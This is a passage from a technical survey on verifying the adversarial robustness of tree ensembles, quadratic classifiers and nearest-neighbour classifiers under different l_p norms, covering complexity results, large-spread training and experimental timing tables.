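| Dataset | Exact radius | Multi-level bound | Linear-program bound | Time per input, MILP | Time per input, multi-level |
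|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.016 | 23 s | 0.585 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 1.29 s |

Across all nine datasets, with both ordinary and robust training, the multi-level bound was between 66% and 100% of the exact average radius. The linear program's bound was always less than a third of the exact average, and solving the linear program took nearly as long as solving the MILP. Partial changes give a close bound for stumps with small scores, but they are a poor approximation here. On a robustly trained ensemble of 200 trees that classifies all ten handwritten digits, the multi-level method certified 78% of test images at a radius of 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten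 minutes for MILP.

Wang and colleagues tested their extension under l_1 on ensembles of 20 trees trained to resist l_infinity attacks. They merged the trees in groups of three, then merged those groups in threes, so each final group held at most nine trees.

| Dataset | l_1 radius | Verified error, MILP | Verified error, multi-level | Seconds, MILP | Seconds, multi-level | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
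| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 8.03% | 8.03% | 0.036 | 0.012 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 33.12% | 33.12% | 0.027 | 0.012 | 2.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0.091 | 0.011 | 8.23 |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | 0.3 | 4.20% | 4.20% | 0.088 | 0.011 | 8 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 8.60% | 8.80% | 0.098 | 0.012 | 8.17 |

The bound is almost exact, even though it lets the attacker use the budget separately in each of three groups. The speed-ups are far smaller than on HIGGS because MILP already takes less than a tenth of a second on these ensembles. MILP took about as long on 20 stumps, so at this size the difference between weak and strong NP-completeness has no visible effect on running time. The l_1 results don't show how the method performs on hundreds of deep trees, where each level leaves many more groups and the attacker can reuse the budget more often.

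### What current tools support

The MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues remains the most flexible exact method. It requires exactly one leaf per tree to be active and ties that leaf to the comparisons on its path. The norm affects only how distance is encoded. The l_infinity norm, which suits the clique method best, makes this program slightly larger because it needs one extra variable for the largest change and one extra constraint per feature.

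Exact verification still takes a lot of computation. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that MILP verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, which train their trees independently. But the number and depth of the trees were tuned separately for each training method, so the difference may come from model size.

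Other tools improve the search or answer related questions. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which searches the graph of leaves one tree at a time. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a search for places where a small rise in one feature changes the output and a further small rise changes it back. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to count the regions where a change to chosen features, such as age or gender, can alter the score substantially.

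| Method | Result | Perturbations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | smallest attack | l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_infinity |
| Chen and colleagues | lower bound on the critical radius | l_infinity, or any box |
| Wang and colleagues | lower bound on the critical radius | every l_p, including l_0 |
| Devos and colleagues | upper and lower bounds on the worst score | l_infinity |
| Chandra and colleagues | glitches anywhere in the input space | a small change to one feature |
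| Naik and colleagues | approximate number of sensitive regions | a limited number of threshold crossings on chosen features |

The multi-level method merges trees in pairs, so it needs at most about log K levels for K trees, but each level can be exponentially harder than the last, and the method often stalls after a few. It also produces an attack only if it reaches the final level. Veritas addresses both problems by building combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the most promising combination so far. It rates each combination by adding the scores of the leaves already chosen to the score of the most harmful compatible leaf in each remaining tree. This rating never underestimates the attacker, so the search can stop at any time with a valid bound. A variant that gives less weight to the remaining trees finds real attacks early.

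Devos and colleagues state the robustness problem for l_infinity, but their search could also handle l_1 and l_2 with the distance test described above. Adding a leaf to a partial combination can only shrink its box, so the box's distance from the input never decreases. The search could therefore safely discard a combination as soon as its box lies outside the ball.

A glitch involves a change in only one feature, so its size is the same under l_1, l_2 and l_infinity. Finding one is nevertheless NP-complete for ensembles of trees of depth four. Checking one feature around a given input is fast, but finding a glitch also requires searching over the values of all the other features. Chandra and colleagues built a tool for this, Vikriti, which uses MILP or a logic solver. In most cases it handled ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth eight within about an hour and a half. For an ordinary robustness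 check, they still used the 2019 verifier of Chen and colleagues, which found 258 violations around 2,200 test inputs.

Naik and colleagues define their distance as the number of features that differ, as in l_0, but apply it to a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each threshold. Moving one feature from 0.5 to 0.95, past thresholds at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, therefore counts as three changes, although the move has an l_0 size of 1 and an l_1 size of 0.45. Their experiments allowed one threshold crossing, on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from three to six. Their tool, XCount, solved 1,552 of 3,194 instances within half an hour each, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting program. It is designed to estimate the true count to within 10% with at least 90% confidence.

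*Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) measures distance by the paths that inputs take through the trees instead of by an l_p norm. Its certificates cover a linear model built from those paths, so they give no guarantee for the original forest or for an l_p change to the input.

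## Can an ensemble be trained so that the check is easy, and under which norms?

Training can remove most of the difficulty by keeping the thresholds of different trees far apart, so that the trees can't interfere with each other. The exact check then takes polynomial time under every norm if the trees vote. If their real-valued scores are summed instead, as in boosting, the check takes polynomial time under l_infinity and l_0 but remains NP-complete under l_1 and l_2.

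### Thresholds that lie far apart

Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble large-spread for a radius ε if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2ε apart. The condition does not restrict how close thresholds within the same tree can be.

For any p above 0, a perturbation of l_p size ε moves each feature by at most ε, so feature i stays between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. This interval has length 2ε, so it can't contain thresholds from two different trees, and changing a feature can affect at most one tree. Any attack on the ensemble therefore splits into attacks on individual trees that change different features. Conversely, the attacker can combine attacks on different trees without one undoing another, as long as their combined size stays within ε.

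The gap has to exceed 2ε because a feature can move both up and down. In an example from the 2023 paper, two trees split on the same feature, one at 10 and the other at 12. The feature's value is 11 and the radius is 2. The attack on the first tree lowers the feature to 10 or below, and the attack on the second raises it above 12. Each attack works alone, but they can't be combined because they need different values of the same feature. Thresholds at 9.5 and 12.5 would have the same problem, even though the gap between them is larger than the radius.

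The condition also prevents one move from affecting two trees, which is what made the knapsack table unsound for ordinary tree ensembles.

The difference between two thresholds on one feature has the same size under every l_p with p above 0, so an ensemble that is large-spread at radius 0.1 under l_1 is also large-spread at 0.1 under l_2 and l_infinity. Under l_0 the attacker can move a changed feature any distance, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough. The formal definition measures the gap in the l_0 norm, where two different thresholds are at distance 1, and requires that distance to exceed twice the number of features the attacker may change. An ensemble can satisfy this only if no two trees test the same feature.

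The condition is easy to meet at small radii but very restrictive at large ones. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 17 trees can use it at a radius of 0.03, at most four at 0.15, and only one at 0.5 or above. This matters more for l_1 and l_2, where realistic radii are often numerically larger than under l_infinity. At the l_2 radius of 0.8 used in the smoothing experiments on stumps, no two trees could use the same pixel.

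### One vote per tree

In a voting ensemble, each tree picks a label and the majority wins. Suppose there are two labels and an odd number of trees, m, so that ties can't occur. For an input that the ensemble labels correctly, Calzavara and colleagues check robustness as follows:

1. For each tree, find the smallest perturbation that reaches a leaf with the wrong label. A tree that already votes for the wrong label needs no change, so its cost is 0.
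2. Sort the trees by this cost.
3. Take the (m + 1)/2 cheapest trees and compute the combined size of their perturbations. The input is robust if this exceeds ε, or if too few trees have a wrong leaf within reach.

Each tree has one vote, and the attacker needs a majority. Choosing the trees that can be fooled with the smallest perturbations minimizes the size of the attack, because replacing any of them with a tree that needs a larger perturbation never makes the attack smaller.

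Suppose five trees test different features. One already votes for the wrong label, and each of the others switches to that label if one of its features moves by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6 respectively. The attacker needs three wrong votes and already has one, so the smallest attack moves two features, by 0.2 and 0.3. Its size is 2 under l_0, 0.5 under l_1, about 0.36 under l_2 and 0.3 under l_infinity.

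For an ensemble with N nodes in total, finding the costs takes O(N) steps and sorting takes O(m log m), so the whole check takes O(N + m log m) steps under any of these norms. In knapsack terms, all the items have the same value, so the lightest ones are the best choice. The l_0 check on stumps is easy because all its items have the same weight.

### Trees with unequal scores

Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their scores. One tree may therefore affect the total far more than another, so the trees that are easiest to attack may not be the most useful targets.

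For boosted ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues define a leaf's adversarial gain as how far the score moves towards the wrong label when the input reaches that leaf instead of its current one. Their example is a tree that first tests whether feature 1 is at most 10. If it is, the tree returns 0.2 when feature 2 is at most 5 and 0.8 otherwise. If feature 1 is above 10, the tree returns 0.3 when feature 2 is at most 8 and 0.6 otherwise. The input is (9.1, 0.1), features change in steps of 0.1, and the attacker wants a higher score.

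| Leaf's score | Change needed | Gain | l_0 cost | l_1 cost | l_infinity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | feature 2 up by 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | feature 1 up by 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | feature 1 up by 1, feature 2 up by 8 | 0.4 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

Under l_0, the leaf with score 0.8 is the best choice, because no other leaf gains as much and none needs fewer changes. Under l_1, reaching it takes five times as much of the budget as reaching the leaf with score 0.3, so the attacker might do better to take the smaller gain here and use the rest of the budget on other trees.

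Let G_ij be the gain from leaf j of tree i, and let δ_ij be the smallest perturbation that reaches this leaf. The variable z_ij is 1 if the attacker chooses the leaf and 0 otherwise. The strongest attack solves this problem:

- maximise the sum of z_ij × G_ij over all trees and leaves;
- keep the l_p size of the sum of z_ij × δ_ij within ε;
- choose at most one leaf in each tree.

If the largest total gain is too small to push the ensemble's score across the decision threshold, the input is robust. The δ_ij of different trees change different features, so the verifier needs only their sizes and doesn't have to construct the combined perturbation.

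Under l_infinity, a combined perturbation is only as large as its largest part, so the attacker can reach together any leaves it can reach separately. The verifier can therefore add up the largest gain in each tree, which takes O(N) steps. For unrestricted trees, this sum is only a bound, because the best leaves may be incompatible.

Under l_0, the numbers of features changed for each tree add up, and the verifier uses a knapsack table with a row for each tree and a column for each total number of changed features. To fill in an entry, it compares keeping the input in its current leaf of that row's tree with moving it to each other leaf it can reach within that column's number of changes.

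Suppose tree A offers a gain of 5 for changing one feature or 6 for changing two, tree B offers 8 for two, and tree C offers 2 for one:

| Trees admitted | No changes | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

With a budget of two features, the best attack uses both on tree B. Choosing leaves by gain per feature would start with the gain of 5 from tree A, leave too little of the budget for tree B, and end at 7. So sorting is not enough for deeper trees under l_0, though it was for stumps, because reaching a leaf in a deeper tree may require changing several features.

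### Why the l_0 check isn't NP-hard

Calzavara and colleagues' l_0 table leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for the check under l_0. They describe the table as pseudo-polynomial, however, and state that the check is NP-hard under l_0 as well as under l_1 and l_2. The l_0 part of their theorem is therefore false unless P = NP. An earlier preprint of the paper contains the same claim and proof.

Filling in the table takes time proportional to the attacker's budget, and the paper calls this pseudo-polynomial because the budget could be much larger than the ensemble. An attacker gains nothing from changing more features than the ensemble tests, so the verifier can cap the budget at that number, which is at most N because each test is a node. The table then has at most N + 1 columns, and filling in each column means looking at every leaf once, so the check takes O(N²) steps. For a dataset with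 254 features, the table never needs more than 255 columns.

The flaw in the proof is the size of the ensemble it constructs. The proof starts from subset sum, as the l_1 proof does. For each number s_i, it creates s_i new features and a tree that tests them one after another. An attacker who changes all s_i features reaches a leaf with a gain of s_i.

The number 5 becomes a chain of five tests, and 10^10, which has eleven digits, becomes a chain of ten billion. The ensemble can therefore be exponentially longer than the subset-sum problem it represents, and no computer can write it out in polynomial time. The paper argues that the translation is fast because it doesn't need to write out every leaf, but the translation still has to write out the tests, and the input alone needs a value for each of the ten billion features.

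Under l_0, the distance to a leaf is the number of features that must change, so encoding a knapsack problem with huge weights requires an equally huge ensemble. Limiting the proof to small numbers doesn't repair it, because subset sum is easy when the numbers are small.

### Why l_1 and l_2 stay hard

For l_1, l_2 and other whole-number p, Calzavara and colleagues use the same table with the p-th powers of the distances as costs. They multiply these costs by a power of ten large enough to make them whole numbers. As with stumps, the algorithm is only pseudo-polynomial, and the verifier can round the costs down if the table becomes too wide.

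The NP-hardness claim is correct for these norms. The stump ensembles that Wang and colleagues construct from knapsack problems have one stump per feature, so no two trees share a feature and the ensembles are large-spread at every radius. The stump theorem applies to large-spread boosted ensembles for every p strictly between 0 and infinity.

So the stump theorem also covers the larger values of p for which the thresholds in the published proof for large-spread ensembles are misplaced. The table compares the exact checks, where T is the number of stumps and d the number of features.

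| Ensemble | l_infinity | l_0 | l_1 and l_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps, added scores | O(T log T) | O(T + d log d) | NP-complete, pseudo-polynomial |
| Large-spread trees, votes | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) |
| Large-spread trees, added scores | O(N) | O(N²) | NP-complete, pseudo-polynomial |
| Unrestricted trees, added scores | strongly NP-complete | strongly NP-complete | strongly NP-complete |

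Large-spread boosted trees follow the same pattern as stump ensembles, which count as large-spread once we merge the stumps on each feature.

Restricting the leaf scores to a grid makes the l_1 and l_2 checks tractable for stumps. It would do the same for large-spread trees and would offer a compromise between voting and boosting.

### How training enforces the condition

A large-spread ensemble is hard to obtain by training an ordinary forest and keeping only trees that satisfy the condition. Calzavara and colleagues prove that deciding whether a forest contains a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. In their random forests, every pair of trees violated the condition because the trees reused the same important features and thresholds.

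Their training program therefore also moves thresholds. It trains a random forest several times larger than needed and adds its trees to the final ensemble one at a time, starting with those that conflict on the fewest features. When two thresholds are too close, it pushes them apart by a random amount and repeats this until no conflicts remain. If that takes too many rounds, it discards the tree. It can also divide the features into groups and train part of the ensemble on each group, so that trees from different groups never conflict.

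Training can be slow for large ensembles and radii. With 101 trees of depth six and the largest radius tested on each dataset, it took between 13 seconds and about half an hour.

For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting library. Once a tree uses a threshold on a feature, later trees cannot use any threshold on that feature within 2ε of it. No thresholds have to be moved after training, and later trees can compensate for the restrictions on earlier ones. If the program runs out of permitted thresholds, it stops adding trees. Under l_0, once a tree uses a feature, no later tree can use it.

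### What the restriction does to accuracy and robustness

Calzavara and colleagues tested their boosted ensembles on three two-class tasks: telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST, telling handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, and detecting web spam. The image datasets have about 14,000 examples and 784 features each, and Webspam has 350,000 examples and 254 features. For both ordinary and large-spread boosting, they trained up to 500 trees and chose the settings with the highest accuracy on separate validation data.

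Their verifier, CARVE-GBM, checked the large-spread ensembles. For ordinary ensembles they used MILP under l_0 and l_1. Under l_infinity they used SILVA, an exact verifier that tracks boxes of inputs through the trees. Both had ten seconds per input, and the ranges in the table come from inputs they couldn't decide in that time. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the ensemble labels correctly and that no permitted perturbation can change. These are the results at the largest radius tested for each norm:

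| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | l_infinity, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.47–0.89 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | l_0, 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | l_1, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MNIST | l_infinity, 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | l_0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.65 | 0.96 |
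| MNIST | l_1, 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.84 |
| Webspam | l_infinity, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61–0.97 | 0.96 |
| Webspam | l_0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not available | 0.79 |
| Webspam | l_1, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not available | 0.89 |

The restriction did not reduce accuracy under l_infinity, and reduced it by at most 0.03 under l_0 and l_1. On Webspam, that 0.03 drop roughly quadrupled the error rate, from about 1% to about 4%. Under l_0, accuracy on Webspam was 0.96 for budgets of one, two and three features, as we would expect, because the l_0 condition forbids shared features whatever the budget.

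Large-spread ensembles were also often more robust, probably because widely separated thresholds make it harder to attack several trees at once. On MNIST, the large-spread ensemble was robust to any change to three pixels on at least 96% of test images, compared with at most 65% for the ordinary ensemble. But on Fashion-MNIST, the large-spread ensemble was less robust at the largest l_1 radius. The paper attributes such cases to the large-spread ensemble being noticeably smaller than the ordinary one.

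The earlier voting ensembles lost more accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues report that accuracy on REWEMA, a malware dataset, fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for 101 trees at the largest l_infinity radius. On Webspam it fell from 0.94 to 0.85.

Calzavara and colleagues compared boosting and voting on Webspam, with 101 trees each and a radius of 0.0006. Accuracy was 0.97 with boosting and 0.85 with voting under l_1, l_2 and l_infinity, and l_2 robustness was 0.96 and 0.82 respectively. Both verifiers finished in seconds, so in this test voting's polynomial guarantee under l_1 and l_2 brought no practical benefit to offset its lower accuracy. The two methods also enforce the spread differently, so boosting may not account for the whole difference.

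### Verification times

To compare speed, Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary boosted ensembles with the same numbers of trees and nodes as the large-spread ones. The table gives the total time in seconds for 500 test inputs, again at the largest radius for each norm.

| Dataset | l_infinity: SILVA | l_infinity: CARVE-GBM | l_0: MILP | l_0: CARVE-GBM | l_1: MILP | l_1: CARVE-GBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
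| Fashion-MNIST | 3,448 | 4 | 23 | 1 | 39 | 4 |
| MNIST | 3 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 46 | 4 |
| Webspam | 2,142 | 4 | 902 | 2 | 424 | 5 |

CARVE-GBM was usually much faster, but its advantage depended on the dataset. On MNIST at an l_infinity radius of 0.01, SILVA took 1 second and CARVE-GBM took 13. The paper doesn't clearly explain why, beyond noting that an NP-hard problem can be easy in particular cases.

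CARVE-GBM's times are shortest for l_0. This doesn't show that l_0 is easier than l_infinity, because each norm has its own ensembles, and these differ in size.

Some of the practical speed-up of large-spread training over ordinary boosting seems to come from smaller ensembles. On Webspam, when the ordinary ensemble was as small as the large-spread one, MILP took 902 seconds for 500 l_0 checks, or about 1.8 seconds per input. On the ordinary ensemble with the best accuracy, MILP reached its ten-second limit on more than 90% of inputs.

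In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, the speed-up grew with the number of trees, from around 10 times to more than 400 times at 125 trees. The true speed-up may be higher, because SILVA and MILP stopped after 30 seconds per input.

Voting ensembles can be much harder to verify on some inputs than on others. Calzavara and colleagues report that, with 101 trees and an l_infinity radius of 0.015 on MNIST, SILVA failed to decide 434 test inputs within a second each. After three minutes per input, 166 remained undecided, and raising the limit to ten minutes decided none of them. CARVE, the verifier for voting ensembles, checked every test input on the corresponding large-spread ensemble in a total of 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory.

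### Threat models for spam detection

Calzavara and colleagues also checked three security properties on classifiers that detect spam accounts and spam links on Twitter. These properties limit how much the score can change, even if the label stays the same:

- Stability lets the attacker set one chosen feature, such as the number of tweets per day, to any value.
- Maximum score decrease limits how far the score can fall when the attacker changes features that are cheap to manipulate.
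- Small neighbourhood lets every feature move by a set multiple of its standard deviation.

The small neighbourhood property is an l_infinity condition with a different allowance for each feature. The other two properties resemble l_0, since they limit which features can change but not by how much. None of the three requires the l_1 or l_2 table. CARVE-GBM verified each property on every test input, in at most 3 seconds for 4,000 accounts and 12 seconds for 63,401 links. Large-spread training lowered accuracy by at most 0.02.

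### Fixed radii and two labels

An ensemble trained for a radius of 0.01 can be checked exactly at that radius or any smaller one. Once the radius reaches half the smallest gap between thresholds in different trees, the trees may interfere with each other. The l_infinity method then gives only a sound bound, and the knapsack table for l_0, l_1 and l_2 may wrongly certify an input. Exact checks at such a radius therefore require a new ensemble, and this training method can't speed up the check on an existing ensemble whose thresholds are too close together.

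All the experiments use two labels, and the conference reviewers noted that performance with more labels is unclear. A boosted classifier with many labels usually has a separate set of trees for each label, and the check compares the scores of two labels at a time. Thresholds would then have to be far apart across both labels' trees, leaving fewer thresholds for each label.

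## Is l_infinity always the easy norm and l_2 the hard one?

No, the l_infinity check is harder than the l_2 check for quadratic classifiers, although it has been at least as easy for every classifier discussed so far. For nearest-neighbour classifiers that use Euclidean distance, both checks are easy and the l_0 check is hard.

### Quadratic classifiers under l_2

A quadratic classifier adds squares and products of features to a linear score. If the attacker changes the input x by δ, the score becomes

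F(x) + g·δ + δᵀAδ,

where g is the gradient of the score at x, and δᵀAδ is shorthand for the sum of A_ij δ_i δ_j over all i and j. The score is convex if δᵀAδ is never negative and concave if it is never positive. If it can take either sign, the quadratic form is indefinite, and the score may have several separate low points. A search that moves downhill can then stop at the wrong one.

Under l_2, a verifier can still find the lowest score in polynomial time, to any chosen precision. In optimisation, minimising a quadratic over a Euclidean ball is called a trust-region problem. The method works as follows:

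1. Rotate the axes so that they point along the eigenvectors of A. The products of different features disappear, and the change in the score becomes the sum of a_i y_i² + g_i y_i, where the y_i are the changes along the new axes, the g_i are the gradient's components along them, and the a_i are the eigenvalues of A. Rotation preserves Euclidean length, so the budget is still y_1² + … + y_d² ≤ ε².
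2. Give each y_i the opposite sign to g_i. This makes the linear term as low as possible and doesn't affect the squares.
3. Write u_i for y_i². Each term becomes a_i u_i − |g_i|√u_i, and the budget becomes u_1 + … + u_d ≤ ε².

The problem is now convex because the first part of each term is linear in u_i, even if a_i is negative, and the negative of a square root is convex. Under l_2, each change counts toward the budget in proportion to its square, and the quadratic part of the score depends on the same squares.

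To solve the convex problem, the verifier charges the attacker a price λ for each unit of budget. At that price the best change along axis i is

y_i = −g_i / (2(a_i + λ)),

and the verifier adjusts λ by bisection until the changes use the whole budget. The price can't be negative, and a_i + λ can't be negative for any axis. If some budget remains at the lowest permitted price and that price is above zero, the attacker spends the remainder along an axis with the most negative a_i. If the price is zero, the lowest score already lies inside the ball.

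The score 4 + y_1² − y_2² + 3.6y_1 + 1.6y_2 has an indefinite quadratic form, because one square has a plus sign and the other a minus. For an l_2 radius of 1, λ = 2 gives the changes y_1 = −3.6/6 = −0.6 and y_2 = −1.6/2 = −0.8, whose squares add up to 1. The lowest score within that radius is therefore 4 − 3.72 = 0.28, which is positive, so the input is robust.

### Maximum cut under l_infinity

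The rotation doesn't help under l_infinity, because it tilts the square so that its sides no longer line up with the axes. The l_infinity check is NP-hard, which we can show with the maximum-cut problem. That problem is to divide a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

Give each node a feature, with the value 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The number of edges between the groups is then

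cut(x) = ¼ × the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all edges,

because an edge contributes 1 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign. Let the classifier's score be t − cut(x), and check the input 0 at an l_infinity radius of 1. The score there is t. The attacker can give the features any values between −1 and 1, but cut(x) is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, where every feature is 1 or −1. Each corner is a division of the nodes. To find out whether some division cuts at least k edges, we set t = k − ½ and check whether the label can flip.

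Any division of a triangle's vertices into two non-empty groups cuts two of the three edges, so the maximum cut is 2. With t = 1.75, the attack (1, 1, −1) lowers the score to −0.25, so the input isn't robust. With t = 2.5, the lowest score is 0.5, so the input is robust.

The numbers in this construction are small, so the check is strongly NP-hard, like the check on unrestricted tree ensembles.

The same classifier is easy to check under l_1 and l_2. The table gives the lowest score within radius r for the triangle, and the critical radius when t = 1.75.

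| Norm | Lowest score | How to find it for any graph | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | t − 2r² | compare the 2^n corners of the cube, or use another exponential search | 0.94 |
| l_2 | t − 0.75r² | compute the largest eigenvalue of the form cut(x) | 1.53 |
| l_1 | t − 0.5r² | compare the 2n corners of the diamond | 1.87 |

### Bounds for the l_infinity check

The l_2 result also gives a sound bound under l_infinity. With n features, the cube of l_infinity radius 1 fits inside a sphere of radius √n, so the attacker can't do more damage in the cube than in the sphere. For the triangle, the sphere has radius √3 and the bound on the cut is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. This certifies the input for t = 2.5 but not for t = 2.1, although the input is robust in both cases.

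*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives a bound for every quadratic classifier and guarantees how far that bound can be from the true value. The verifier replaces each feature's change with a vector of length at most ε, and each product of two changes with the inner product of their vectors. An extra unit vector handles the linear terms. The result is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that can be solved to any chosen precision in polynomial time. Every real attack corresponds to vectors that all lie along one line, so the programme covers it and the bound is sound.

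For the triangle, the best solution is three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The squared distance between each pair is 3, so the programme's value is ¼ × 9 = 2.25, the same as the bound from the sphere.

If the programme can't certify the input, the verifier converts the programme's vectors into a perturbation. It draws a random Gaussian vector, takes its inner product with the part of each vector perpendicular to the extra vector, and adds that vector's component along the extra vector. On average, the resulting perturbation does as much damage as the programme predicts. A single feature changes by about ε, but the largest of n random changes is typically about √(log n) times as large. After enough draws, the verifier finds an attack of size at most Cε√(log n) with high probability, where C is a constant.

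For every quadratic classifier, the method either proves that no attack exists within ε or finds one at a somewhat larger radius. No fast verifier has a comparable guarantee for all tree ensembles unless P = NP. Awasthi and colleagues also explain why the factor √(log n) would be hard to improve. A method with a factor of γ would approximate quadratic programming with ±1 variables within about γ², and the best known polynomial-time algorithm for that problem achieves log n.

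The same factor appears in training. If some quadratic classifier makes no errors within radius ε, Awasthi and colleagues' training algorithm finds one with few errors within a radius smaller by a factor of order √(log n). To prove that training is hard, they construct a set of about n² training points that forces any robust quadratic classifier to be close to a chosen hard one. The hardness of the check doesn't directly imply that training is hard, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is robust at any single input.

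*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* describes an exact l_infinity method for classifiers built from polynomials of any degree. It uses branch and bound, with a convex lower bound on the score in each box. If feature i lies between l_i and u_i, the method adds

α(x_i − l_i)(x_i − u_i)

to the score for every feature. These terms are zero at the ends of the intervals and negative between them, so they never raise the score, and a large enough α makes the result convex. If the lowest value of the convex function is positive, the box contains no attack. Otherwise the method cuts the widest interval in half and tries again.

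For the triangle, the smallest α that works is 0.75, and the first bound is t − 2.25. The bound stays at t − 2.25 until the signs of at least two features are fixed. At t = 2.1, the method has to split the cube into six boxes before every bound is positive, which is hardly better than trying all eight corners.

### Quadratic classifiers under l_1 and l_0

The l_1 check on the triangle was easy because the triangle's score is concave. The attacker tries to minimise the score, and a concave score reaches its minimum at a corner of the permitted set. The l_1 diamond in d dimensions has only 2d corners, each of which puts the whole budget into one feature, so a verifier can test them all. Testing corners under l_1 works this way for every concave quadratic score, whereas under l_infinity the number of corners doubles with each added feature.

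For quadratic scores in general, the l_1 check is NP-hard. Take a graph with one feature per node, and let the score be t minus the sum of x_i x_j over all edges. The input is 0 and the l_1 radius is 1. At each corner of the diamond only one feature differs from 0, so every product is 0 and the score is still t. The best attack is elsewhere:

- Negative values never help, because replacing every x_i with its absolute value can't lower the sum.
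- If the attacker changes two features whose nodes have no edge between them, the score contains no product of the two. Moving budget from one to the other therefore changes the score at a constant rate, and the attacker loses nothing by moving all of it one way.
- Repeating this step leaves only features whose nodes are all joined to one another, which form a clique. For a clique of k nodes, the best choice is 1/k for each, and the sum is then (k − 1)/(2k).

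The largest possible sum is therefore ¼ if the largest clique has two nodes, ⅓ if it has three and ⅜ if it has four. With t = 0.3, an attack exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. We can test for a clique of any size by choosing t between two neighbouring values, and testing for such a clique is NP-complete. Testing only the corners would wrongly certify every input of this kind.

Under l_0 even convex scores are hard to check. Suppose we have 3K elements and a list of sets, each with three elements. It is NP-complete to decide whether K of the sets together contain every element. Give each set a feature, and let the score be

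(sum over the elements of (total of the features whose sets contain that element − 1)²) − ½.

At 0 the score is 3K − ½, and the attacker may change K features. If K sets contain all the elements, they contain each exactly once, and setting their features to 1 lowers the score to −½. If no K sets contain all the elements, at least one element has a total of 0 and contributes 1, so the score is at least ½. As in choosing the best K variables for a regression, the difficulty is that the usefulness of each choice depends on the others.

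A convex score is easy to verify under l_1, l_2 and l_infinity, because the attacker minimises a convex function over a convex set. A concave score is easy to verify under l_0 if features can take any value, because changing a single feature far enough flips the label, unless no feature affects the score.

### Nearest neighbours: two distances

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each input the majority label of the k examples closest to it. A nearest-prototype classifier works the same way with k = 1, but training chooses the stored points, so it needs fewer of them.

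Checking the robustness of a nearest-neighbour classifier involves two distances: the one the classifier uses to find neighbours and the one the threat model uses to limit the perturbation. They can be based on different norms, and both affect how hard the check is.

Suppose the classifier uses Euclidean distance and k = 1. An attacker succeeds by moving the input closer to some rival example a, one with another label, than to every example c with the input's own label. For one pair, the condition is

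||x − a||² < ||x − c||².

Expanding both sides gives ||x||² on the left and on the right, and these cancel. What remains is

2(c − a)·x < ||c||² − ||a||²,

which is linear in x. The inputs that are closer to a than to any own-label example therefore form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

For each rival example, the verifier finds the nearest point of that polyhedron, and the smallest of these distances is the critical radius. Finding the nearest point under l_infinity is a linear programme that minimises r subject to |δ_i| ≤ r for every feature. Under l_1 it is also a linear programme, which minimises the sum of the s_i subject to |δ_i| ≤ s_i for every feature. Under l_2 it is a convex quadratic programme. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the exact l_2 method for k = 1, along with upper and lower bounds for larger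 k. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) extended the exact check to l_1 and l_infinity and to features with valid ranges.

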